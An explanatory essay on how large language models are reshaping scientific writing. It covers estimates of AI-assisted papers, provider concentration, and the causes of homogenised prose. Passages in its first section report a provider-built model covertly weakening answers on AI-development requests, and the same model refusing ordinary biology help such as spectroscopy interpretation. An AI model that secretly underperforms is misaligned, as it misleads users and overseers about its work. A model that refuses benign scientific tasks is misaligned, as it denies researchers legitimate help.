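# Scientific independence and diversity of thought when a few AI companies supply the text of science

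## What is the worry about AI companies supplying the text of science?

Scientists increasingly write their papers with the help of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on LLMs owned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respectively. Critics fear that papers, and perhaps the ideas in them, may grow more alike, that unpublished work may end up on company servers, and that a few firms may gain a say in how science produces knowledge. Writers often treat these fears as one, although evidence for one of them is rarely evidence for another.

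In April 2024 Liang, Zhang and colleagues, a group based mostly at Stanford University, gave an early statement of the worry in *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*. They estimated from shifts in word frequency how much scientific text ChatGPT had substantially altered, and warned that if one private company's model made most of the changes, there could be risks to "the security and independence of scientific practice". An enlarged version, *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 and put the share at more than a fifth of sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. In this version, the warning no longer depended on one company's model making most of the changes. The team acknowledged that scientists also use models other than ChatGPT, but held that heavy reliance on company-owned LLMs still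 raises concerns about "the security and autonomy of scientific work". Among the questions they left to future research was how the dominance of a few for-profit organisations might affect the independence of scientific output.

Liang and colleagues raised that question but did not test it. They measured word frequencies and did not compare one company's model with another's, or company models with public ones. Nor did they look at what happens to a draft after a scientist pastes it into a chat window. They did find more signs of LLM use in computer science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract. The models may make abstracts more alike, or researchers in crowded fields may use them to publish faster. Neither explanation depends on who owns the models. A further comparison gave some support to the first explanation, but they caution that all these associations are correlations.

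Others have since put the point more strongly. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that universities could decline from originators of foundational knowledge to consumers of systems that others design. In *Maxwell's Ghosts*, Friedl (2026) treats AI as a new "epistemic infrastructure" and asks what risks follow when commerce organises it. Rincon (2026) is the angriest, in *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts the day before, and Rincon took the release as marketing meant to tell researchers that they must buy the company's tools or disappear. That is one academic's opinion, but it shows that the worry now extends well beyond prose style.

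### What a language model does and what its provider controls

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If an abstract so far ends with "These results", the next word could be "show", "suggest" or "underscore". Their probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually begins with predicting text from huge collections of writing. Later, in preference training, the model learns to give answers that human or automated raters score highly. A scientist who accepts "underscore" is accepting, in a very small way, the results of this training. Many scientists evidently do accept such words. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article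 full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) found that "underscore" and related words had become up to 29 times as common.

A model's provider is the company that trains or runs it and sets the terms on which others use it. Providers choose the training text, set the price, and decide how the model behaves by default. The training text now includes journal articles. *Scientists Increasingly Using AI to Help Write Papers* reports that publishers such as Wiley and Taylor and Francis license their papers for training.

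A company that controls a model's default behaviour can weaken the model's answers without telling users. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed, deep inside the 319-page safety document for its new model, Claude Fable 5, that the model would do this for requests about cutting-edge AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protest from AI researchers that followed. Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within a day or so, it apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept them in place.

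A provider controls access to its models, but shares that control with its government. That same week, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company complied by switching both off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Even then, the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports failing to get the model's help with anything related to biology, including interpreting some spectroscopy data.

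The last way an AI company could exert influence is through the data it stores. Anthropic says in its statement that it keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. That data would presumably include unpublished drafts.

All this applies most fully to closed models. Their providers keep the weights (the trained parameters) private, so people can use the models only through the provider's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the original developer no longer controls access or stored data. But the developer's training choices still shape the model, and the training data may still be secret.

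How much this matters for a given paper depends on how the author used the model. LLM-assisted text is text that a model has drafted, rewritten, translated or edited to any degree. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) cites a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, in which 28% used LLMs to edit papers, 8% to translate them and 8% to write a first draft. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI writing in 29% of the US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026. They disclose that Claude drafted parts of their own discussion of results and of a data appendix, and that they then revised the text heavily. Liang and colleagues tried to exclude the lightest uses from their count. When they had an LLM proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one percentage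 point.

Some scientists use AI for more than reading and writing text. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use, but scientists exploring new directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate.

### Independence and diversity

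Scientific independence is the ability of researchers and their institutions to choose their questions, methods, wording and conclusions without control by an outside party with its own interests. Elephant in the Lab's *There is a model for that* emphasizes the choice of questions, arguing that the danger in corporate AI systems is that scientists stop working on problems they have defined themselves.

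After OpenAI released manuscripts in mathematics, for example, an advisory group in the field warned that companies that choose which researchers interpret AI results could limit the community's agency and pull it towards company priorities. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) recounts the episode and OpenAI's answer, which gives outside working groups independence over their conclusions. A group with that independence can still spend its year on problems a company selected.

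Epistemic diversity is variety in the questions, methods, assumptions and interpretations within a research community. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example in a debate between four groups of scientists. Eric Schulz's group assumes that an LLM resembles a knowledgeable research assistant. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West assume that an LLM models only the forms of words, and they recommend small special-purpose tools instead. If everyone in the field started from the same one of these assumptions, nobody would dispute it.

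Science can lose either independence or diversity without losing the other. If a consortium of universities built and owned a model, and every scientist polished papers with it, they would not depend on a company. Their prose could still converge, because the same training run would influence all of it. If a company's model instead preserved each author's style and suggested different ideas to different users, papers would stay varied, but the company could still raise the price, withdraw the service or keep the drafts.

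Separating the effects of LLM use, shared models and private ownership takes different comparisons. Comparing assisted papers with unassisted ones can show what using an LLM does. To see what happens when everyone uses the same few, researchers have to compare a community that shares a model with one that uses many. To see the effect of private ownership, they have to compare company models with public ones, or look directly at what companies do with their control. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that LLMs standardise language and reasoning because they mirror patterns in their training data and because more and more people rely on the same ones. That argument would apply equally to models owned by a government.

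### The chain of claims

The full worry combines five claims, and each could turn out true or false on its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists use LLMs widely for their text | Signs of assistance in a large and rising share of papers, in many fields | Use that stays within a few fields, or stops at spelling and grammar |
| A few companies supply the models | Most assisted text coming from two or three providers | Scientists spreading their work over many models, or running open-weight ones themselves |
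| Wording converges | Papers by different authors growing more alike after late 2022, most of all among users | Favourite LLM words spreading while papers stay as different from one another as before |
| Ideas converge | A narrower range of questions and methods among users than among similar non-users | A steady range of topics, or a narrowing that began before LLMs |
| Owners gain power over access, content and data | Researchers losing access or receiving altered answers at an owner's decision, with no good substitute | Easy switching between models, and enforceable limits on what owners keep |

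Some of these claims can be true without the others. The last depends on the first two but could hold even if papers never grew more alike. Wording may converge even with many suppliers, since adding suppliers changes little if rival companies' models all write in much the same way.

The most contested part of the worry is probably the claim that supplying the wording also shapes the ideas. Bender, Bergstrom and West reject the division between doing science and writing it up as a "false dichotomy". They see writing as part of the inquiry, so a scientist who hands over the text also hands over some of the thinking. Schulz's group is an awkward counterexample, because GPT-4 wrote the first draft of its contribution to the same debate, yet its position is plainly at odds with Bender's. But GPT-4 worked from notes of a meeting, so the group had presumably worked out its ideas already, and the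 case is little evidence about people who start with the model.

A large study also gives some reason to doubt that ideas change along with wording. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. Of 14,484 common words, 796 rose significantly in frequency after 2022 and 199 declined. To track topics, they measured how much the technical terms differed between pairs of papers from the same year. The average difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers did become more similar, but the trend was nearly linear and began years before ChatGPT.

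In the health and life sciences, most of the apparent decline in diversity disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases of the kind found in licensing notices and statements of authors' roles. Before the phrases were removed, the decline had seemed to steepen after 2022, as the critics predict. The corrected result weakens the claim that LLMs have already narrowed the topics of science. It leaves open whether they have narrowed assumptions or interpretations, because two papers on different proteins can use exactly the same reasoning and share almost no technical terms.

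### The opposing case

One defense of LLM assistance is that it helps scientists who didn't grow up speaking English. English dominates scientific publishing, and Liang and colleagues write of a "tax" on these scientists. Thelwall and Kousha call translation and polishing by LLMs "a welcome development" because it lowers the language barrier. An author whose phrasing has counted against good work may use an LLM precisely to sound more like everyone else.

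Assistance also saves time. Schulz's group reports better drafts, code and summaries in its own laboratories, but admits that this experience may be biased. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it lets them finish research tasks faster. That figure is probably inflated, since all three authors work for OpenAI, one as a contractor, and they surveyed scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan. Still, people who had seen no benefit would be unlikely to answer that way.

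Scientists have long relied on private firms, buying instruments and software from them and publishing in journals they own. Pooley describes how commercial publishers, led by Elsevier, have for about a decade mined scholars' work and behaviour for prediction products that they sell back to universities. Pooley presents the publishers' AI ventures as the latest stage of the same campaign and does not find this history reassuring, although one could, because research carried on.

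AI companies differ most from older suppliers of scientific tools when their product is the text itself. A microscope maker doesn't supply a written interpretation of the results, but a language model can produce one. The owner's influence depends on how scientists use the model. A scientist who has it fix the grammar of a finished draft gives its owner about as much influence over the conclusions as the maker of a spell-checker has, but asking it what to study next gives the owner considerably more.

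## How much scientific text is written with AI, and with whose models?

Few scientists disclose in their papers that an LLM helped with the writing. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, searched the full text of astronomy preprints for such disclosures, excluding mentions of the Gemini telescopes and people named Claude. They found disclosures in 0.81% of the papers from 2025. Researchers report far more use in surveys, so estimating how much of the literature is LLM-assisted requires analyzing the writing itself.

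### Counting the words that LLMs favour

Most estimates of AI use in scientific writing rely on marker words, whose frequency rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied a method from epidemiology to the words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. Epidemiologists can estimate a pandemic's death toll by comparing all the deaths in a year with the number expected in a normal one. Kobak and colleagues found that "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as the trend from 2021 and 2022 predicted, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many.

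They found 379 style words that appeared more often than expected, two-thirds of them verbs. Covid-19 had also changed the vocabulary of medicine, but the words that surged then were nearly all about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". A new disease gives authors new things to write about, but it doesn't explain why so many would start using words like "delve". The team concluded that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with an LLM.

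In August 2026, two members of that team and Lena Holzwarth, also at the University of Tübingen, published a stronger version of the method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They applied it to the full text of 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a US government archive of open-access biomedical research.

The method is easiest to follow with a single marker word. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain the word, and *p* the share that would contain it if LLMs did not exist. Nobody can observe *p* after 2022, so the team fits a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extends it. Now suppose that a fraction *b* of papers had some help from an LLM, and that a share *m* of those papers contain the word. The other papers contain it at the old rate, *p*. The observed share is then a mixture of the two groups:

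*q* = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *b* × *m*

Solving for *b* gives the fraction of papers with LLM help:

*b* = (*q* − *p*) / (*m* − *p*)

The trouble is *m*. Since nobody knows which papers had help, nobody can count how many of them contain the word. But *m* is a share, so it can't be larger than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it could possibly be, and therefore makes the whole fraction as small as it could be. The result is a lower bound:

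*b* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In December 2025, half of all abstracts in the collection contained the word "these", while the old trend predicted 33%. An LLM can only add "these" to an abstract that would otherwise have lacked it. About two-thirds of abstracts (1 − *p* = 0.67) would have lacked it, and a quarter of those gained it (0.17 / 0.67 = 0.25). If LLM use was just as likely in the remaining third, at least a quarter of all abstracts had LLM help. The excess of 17 percentage points is too low an estimate because it leaves out LLM use in that remaining third.

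A quarter is still likely to be an underestimate, because many assisted abstracts won't contain "these". Counting the papers that contain at least one of a set of marker words reduces this problem, because an assisted paper is unlikely to lack every word on a long list. As the list grows, *m* gets closer to 1, and the bound gets closer to the true share.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of marker words. A set of the 200 rarest markers gave a bound of only 0.11 for the same abstracts, since many assisted abstracts contain none of them. But if very common words are added, almost every human-written paper will contain at least one word from the set, so 1 − *p* becomes tiny, and dividing by it magnifies any small error in *p*. Holzwarth and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs, discarded those with too much random error, and kept the set that gave the highest bound. With that set, nearly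 every paper contained a marker word, so *m* also had to be near 1. They therefore treat the result as an estimate of LLM use rather than a minimum.

They also tried the procedure on simulated papers, where they knew the right answer, and its estimates were within two percentage points every time. This supports the arithmetic, but the simulation supplied the human word frequencies directly, whereas the real analysis has to extrapolate them. The test therefore didn't check the riskiest assumption, that a line through the 2018 to 2022 frequencies still describes how people would write in 2025.

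### Nine papers in ten

By this method, 89% of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 showed signs of LLM assistance. The figure for all of 2025 was 77%, up from 52% in 2024 and 19% in 2023. Kobak at first thought the team had made a mistake, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a report for *China Science Daily*.

The team also compared sections of papers, using random samples of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, because a longer section gives authors more chances to use an LLM and the LLM more chances to use a marker word. In December 2025, 68% of the samples from Discussion sections showed signs of assistance, compared with 32% of those from Methods sections. The figure for entire Methods sections was 54%, which suggests that authors get help with only some passages there. Assistance is therefore most common in the Discussion, where authors interpret their results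 and a model's tendencies could most influence the conclusions.

Countries differ even more. For all of 2025, the estimates range from 85% in South Korea and 82% in China down to 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. Language is the obvious explanation, since the combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for all the others.

The low British estimate of 28% is uncertain, though. In 2022, 91% of British papers already contained at least one of the marker words that the team used for countries, and by 2025 the share had risen only to 95%. The estimate implies that about 93% would have contained one without LLMs. If that share were 92%, the estimate would be about 38%, and if it were 94%, about 17%. The same one-point error would barely change the Chinese estimate, because the share of Chinese papers with a marker word rose much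 further, from 75% to 97%. The British figure could also be too low because, as Kobak and colleagues had already suggested, native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and deleting words that sound unnatural.

### Why other estimates are lower

The formula for *b* also helps explain why published figures differ so much. The 13.5% that Kobak and colleagues found for 2024 is the excess, *q* − *p*, for sets of words, without the division. With the division and better sets, the estimate for abstracts in 2024 is 31%. The two collections differ somewhat, but most of the increase from 13.5% to 31% comes from the method.

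Liang and colleagues estimated the unknown *m* directly by producing LLM text themselves. They had an LLM reduce paragraphs that people wrote before ChatGPT to outlines, then write a full paragraph from each outline. This gave them human and machine versions of much the same content, so they could measure how often each word appears in human and in LLM sentences.

Liang and colleagues estimated the share of LLM-written sentences with a mixture model, which finds the blend of two known sources that best fits the observed data. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences, and a new batch of papers has it in 2% of sentences. A blend with 25% LLM sentences would produce that rate, because (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. The researchers did this with the full vocabulary at once, choosing the blend that made the observed sentences most probable. When they tested the model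 on mixtures of known composition, its error stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

These figures are shares of sentences altered by an LLM. By September 2024, the share was more than a fifth in computer science abstracts, but only 8.9% in the abstracts of Nature portfolio journals and 7.7% in mathematics. A share of sentences can be far lower than a share of papers. If nine out of ten 200-sentence papers each contained ten sentences rewritten by an LLM, accurate counts would show that 90% of the papers were assisted and 4.5% of the sentences were altered.

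The mixture model has its own weakness, because *m* depends on which model the researchers use and how they prompt it. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 18% and the other 35%.

*The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) covers the widest range of fields. Siler scored 7.3 million articles from four publishers (Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS) by how often they used 228 marker words, and estimated that 57% of articles showed LLM influence in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Holzwarth and colleagues consider this too low. They think Siler's method, which compares the spread of scores before and after 2022, assumes that human and assisted papers never have the same score. But some people often use words like "notably" in their own writing, and some assisted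 papers rarely use them. The two results are also closer than they look, because Siler's 57% is for all of 2025 and should be compared with 77%. Part of the remaining gap could come from fields that use LLMs less than biomedicine does.

Saad and Ting estimated *m* another way. They used the 392 astronomy papers whose authors declared LLM use as examples of assisted prose, then measured how often marker words appeared, relative to length, in 207,111 papers. They estimated that 54% of the papers from 2025 and 87% of those from the first half of 2026 had some LLM assistance. This assumes that authors who use LLMs without declaring it use marker words as heavily as those who declare it. If the declared papers had twice the rate of marker words of undeclared assisted papers, the 2025 estimate would rise by 22 points.

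The astronomers are unusually open about how much their estimate depends on the baseline. Their figure of 54% assumes that the use of marker words would have kept rising at its pre-2020 pace. If human usage had instead stopped changing in 2020, the estimate would be 80%. That range is much wider than the statistical error of about eight points, and analyzing more papers wouldn't narrow it, because the uncertainty is about how people would have written without LLMs. Across all the variants they tried, the estimate for 2025 never fell below 36%.

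They also raise an objection that applies to the biomedical figure. They used the approach of Holzwarth and colleagues on whole astronomy papers, but replaced the marker words with neutral words such as "galaxy" and "temperature", which LLMs have no reason to favour. This still gave an estimate that 51% of papers in 2025 were LLM-assisted, because the typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. If biomedical papers have been growing in a similar way, the 89% is too high. The biomedical study's 255-word samples don't have this problem, so the results based on them are more reliable.

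Other errors make the estimates too low. "Delve" became notorious in early 2024, and its use has since fallen. Thelwall and Kousha likewise found that some marker words declined between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising. Saad and Ting estimate that assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. An old word list will therefore miss more and more assisted papers. But people who read a lot of LLM prose may pick up its habits, which would make their unassisted writing look assisted.

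The exact percentages deserve little trust because so many errors are possible. But groups using quite different methods agree that AI assistance has risen steeply since 2023, and three of them estimate that more than half of papers used it in 2025. We can safely say that most biomedical papers used it at the end of that year, and we can say the same of astronomy papers in 2026 with more confidence.

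### Papers touched and text produced

The estimate of 89% counts every paper in which an LLM left traces, even in a single paragraph, so it doesn't measure the share of text written with AI. When Holzwarth and colleagues drew one random 255-word sample from each full paper, only 40% of the samples from December 2025 showed signs of assistance. That figure still counts any passage an LLM touched, and one edited sentence containing "notably" can be enough for a passage to count.

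Richard She's *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (January 2026) looked for passages actually written by AI and found a much lower number. The study ran papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals through Pangram, a commercial detector that judges text in chunks of several hundred words. Among papers published in 2025, 12.4% had at least one chunk classified as AI-written. Six papers out of 5,077 appeared to be entirely AI-written, and none of the six disclosed it.

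This detector did well on the controls, although detectors in general have a poor reputation. It classified all 1,000 papers from 2021 as human-written. Richard She also had several leading models rewrite sections of old papers. The detector flagged every rewritten section, except those from a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had just released, for which it fully flagged seven of ten abstracts. It therefore probably misses some text from the newest models. The sample also leaves out Methods sections and includes selective journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where the detector found hardly any AI-written text. These factors explain some of the gap between 12.4% and the 77% that Holzwarth and colleagues report for the same year. Most of the rest is probably due to AI editing, which changes some words without replacing the author's prose.

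| Study | Text examined | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts with LLM help, as a minimum | 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Sentences that an LLM substantially altered | 22.5% |
| Siler | Articles from four publishers, 2025 | Articles with signs of LLM influence | 57% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers, 2025 | Papers with signs of LLM help | 54% |
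| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, December 2025 | Papers with signs of LLM help anywhere | 89% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 255-word samples of the same papers | Samples with signs of LLM help | 40% |
| She | Papers from 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Papers with at least one AI-written passage | 12.4% |

Authors' own declarations also suggest that they use AI mainly for editing. Saad and Ting read 513 declarations in astronomy papers, and almost all gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. Those authors may not be typical, since someone who had generated an entire Discussion section would have more reason not to disclose it. Marker words can't settle whether AI edited a paper or wrote it. Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, said that papers end up with similar textual features however much of the writing the AI did, which makes it hard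 for journals to identify the low-quality ones.

A model's owner has much less influence over text the model edits than over text it drafts, so these figures are mildly reassuring about scientific independence. But they cover only one point in time, and authors who start by using AI to correct their text may later ask it for drafts.

### What researchers report

Surveys can check these estimates without relying on word choice. Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten. In 2023, about a fifth of respondents said they used LLMs on their manuscripts, including 20% of 3,838 postdocs in one survey and 21% of 1,659 authors in another. The publisher Wiley surveyed 1,043 researchers in spring 2024, and 38% reported using LLMs for proofreading and editing and 40% for help with translation. In summer 2025, Wiley asked about writing assistance in general, and over 70% reported using LLMs for it.

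The rise from 2024 is only a rough guide, because Wiley's later question was broader and at most 557 people answered it, some of them outside academia. Holzwarth and colleagues take the 70% as support for their own estimates, and add that people tend to underreport their use of AI.

The share of papers that are LLM-assisted could also exceed the share of researchers who use LLMs because a paper usually has several authors, and it takes only one of them to make it LLM-assisted. Suppose four authors each write part of a paper, and each has a 30% chance of using an LLM, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so 76% of such papers would be LLM-assisted even though most of the authors didn't use an LLM. Real co-authors don't divide the writing so evenly, but the effect is large enough that a survey could find well under 89% of researchers using LLMs without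 refuting the 89% figure for papers.

Open acknowledgement of AI use is becoming more common in some fields. Liang and colleagues checked 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found two that disclosed LLM use. Abrishami, at the research institute Epoch AI, found acknowledgements in 17% of biology preprints (*LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*). In mathematics, the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

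The mathematics figure covers any use of AI, and 6% of the preprints credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may be acknowledging AI because it helped with a proof, which authors think is worth declaring, while astronomers may see no more need to mention ChatGPT than a spell-checker.

### Whose models?

Widespread AI assistance would threaten scientific independence less if scientists spread their use across many providers. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100.

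Suppose two markets have four providers each. In the first, the shares are 75%, 10%, 10% and 5%, and their squares add up to 5,625 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 5,850. In the second, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and their squares add up to 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Both markets would be highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800. But if the leading model became unavailable, three-quarters of all users in the first market would be looking for a replacement at the same time, while a scientist in the second would find most of the market's capacity with other providers.

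Calculating the index for science requires each provider's share of AI-assisted scientific text, and these shares are unknown. The closest available figure is for web traffic. Liang and colleagues cite it to justify studying only ChatGPT, which they say accounts for more than three-quarters of worldwide internet traffic in its category. If ChatGPT had the same share of assisted scientific text, the index would be at least 5,625, however the other providers divided the rest. But there is little reason to think it does, because the traffic figure counts visits by everyone, not just scientists, and doesn't measure how much text each visitor uses. The figure is also old, from a study whose data end in September 2024. The OpenAI-affiliated survey of scientists by Liao and colleagues can't provide the shares either, because it sampled people who already had ChatGPT accounts.

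The standard marker-word method can't identify which provider's model produced a text, as Kobak and colleagues acknowledge. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) tried to identify the provider more directly in *Beyond Via*. They had models from four families (OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name) rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, then trained classifiers to recognise which family had rewritten an abstract.

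The classifiers were right 80% to 90% of the time when choosing between two model families, but only about 60% of the time when choosing among all four, where guessing would have scored 25%. That is too inaccurate for measuring market shares, and the test was easier than classifying real abstracts. Each test abstract had passed through one model, with one of two known instructions, while a real one may have passed through more than one model and several co-authors. When the researchers added human-written abstracts, the classifiers mistook at least a fifth of them for the work of an LLM.

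Geng and colleagues then looked for traces of particular models in real abstracts. Nearly all the models they tested use "furthermore" often, but the small GPT-5 nano does not. In abstracts on arXiv, the preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, use of the word rose steeply and has lately fallen back towards its old trend. Geng and colleagues suggest that scientists may have moved to GPT-5 nano or similar models, but scientists may equally have learned to delete "furthermore", as they did "delve". "Via" and "beyond" have become more common in paper titles since 2025, but this can't be traced to one company's models, because both GPT-5 and DeepSeek models use these words often.

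For their most ambitious estimate, they use 2,741 common words and find the blend of human writing and model styles that best matches the observed frequencies. In that blend, the share of text resembling GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, first grows and then shrinks. They conclude that the GPT series has had a significant impact on arXiv abstracts and that there is probably considerable use of other models too. The estimates change with the choice of words, and text that resembles GPT-3.5's may not come from an OpenAI model. The study therefore gives some support to the view that OpenAI has been the leading supplier, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's share is nearer 40% or 75%.

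It is also uncertain whose models scientists in China use. About a fifth of the biomedical papers in the PubMed Central collection have a first author there, and AI assistance is very common among them. Much of this text may involve no American model, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and Chinese companies have capable models of their own. However, Holzwarth and colleagues cite a study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2025) which found that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it.

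Even a perfect survey of which tools scientists use might not show whose models they use, because a publisher or a small company can sell a writing assistant that passes the text to a large provider's model. The connection is obvious with Prism, OpenAI's own writing tool for scientists, but users of other tools may not know whose model they are using. Suppose that, in the invented market with shares of 75%, 10%, 10% and 5%, one of the 10% firms and the 5% firm both rent their model from the leader. Counted by model, the market is then split 90% to 10%, and the index rises from 5,850 to 8,200.

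The company that runs an open-weight model need not be its developer, which also complicates the count. Geng and colleagues, for example, ran some of their DeepSeek models on the servers of Alibaba, another Chinese company. Shares should therefore be counted by developer if the concern is uniform prose, and by the company running the servers if the concern is unpublished drafts.

Authors could supply much of the missing information by naming the tool and version they used. At astronomy's 2025 disclosure rate, a count based on these statements would cover fewer than one paper in a hundred, all from authors who volunteered the information. AI providers have far more data. Liao and colleagues have already studied scientists' ChatGPT messages, and other companies could allow similar studies. Researchers could use the companies' logs to measure how much text scientists request from each model,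 but not how much of it is published.

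## Why do texts written with AI come out alike?

All the models learn from much the same text, favour probable wording, and go through training that narrows their answers further. They also tend to run on similar default instructions, and many users accept the results unchanged. Different companies' models still differ somewhat in style, enough that Geng and colleagues could usually tell two model families apart.

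### How a model comes to prefer one phrase

Companies rarely publish their training data, but *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how models judge legal questions, suggests that many models are trained on the same large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl's free archive. The computer scientist Emily Wenger exaggerates when she says, in an article from Duke University, that commercial models have all learned from "the entirety of the internet". Companies filter what they collect and also license private text. But any model that has processed millions of published abstracts will have learned the same conventions for writing one.

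Models are also trained on one another's output, which can pass one company's style into another organisation's model. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers, unusually, released the training data along with the weights. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that one version was trained on about 2.3 million worked examples written by two Chinese models, and another on examples written by three of OpenAI's GPT models.

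Texts written with AI become more alike when a model uses common phrases even more often than people do. Shared data alone would not make them uniform. If a model had learned exactly how often people use each phrase, and used each one at that rate, its texts would vary in phrasing as much as people's do.

Suppose scientists continue the words "These results" in five ways, at the rates in the second column below. Sharpening this distribution means raising each probability to a power greater than 1, then rescaling so that they add up to 100%. With a power of 2, "show that" first goes from 0.5 to 0.25. The five squares add up to 0.325, so after rescaling, the probability of "show that" is 0.25 / 0.325, or about 77%.

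| "These results ..." | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| show that | 50% | 77% |
| suggest that | 20% | 12% |
| indicate that | 15% | 7% |
| are consistent with | 10% | 3% |
| hint that | 5% | 1% |

The chance that two authors both receive a given phrase is its probability squared, so the chance that their phrases match is the sum of the five squares. Before sharpening, that is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025, or about 33%. After sharpening, it is 61%, though someone who read only one author's paper would notice nothing odd. The cautious phrases also nearly vanish, so what looks like a change in style also makes the claims more confident.

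Software performs this calculation when someone halves a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Preference training can have a similar effect at an unchanged temperature. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer the answer that is already more probable under an untuned model, even when both answers are equally correct. Training on their ratings therefore makes "show that" even more probable. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the additional raters share this preference for familiar answers.

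### Where the variety goes

Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage of training, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure when its answers lost their variety. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task, from summarising to writing stories, and used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to measure how much the answers differed.

The version that learned from two Chinese models lost 62% of its variety while imitating their examples, and preference training then removed only another 4 points. A second version went on to imitate examples from a wider range of sources. After that stage it had 38% less variety than at the start, and preference training removed another 23 points. Both versions ended with little more than a third of their original variety. Models that skipped imitation and preference training and went straight to practising automatically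 scored tasks kept 93% on average.

So preference training is not always the main cause, because narrow examples can reduce variety before any rater is involved. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that researchers most consistently blame post-training, which covers all the stages after a model has learned to predict text. The Olmo results fit that account. They also suggest that the narrowing is partly a design decision, since a developer could preserve more variety by choosing broader examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found some combinations of model and data in which the fine-tuned model's output was more varied than the text it was supposed to match.

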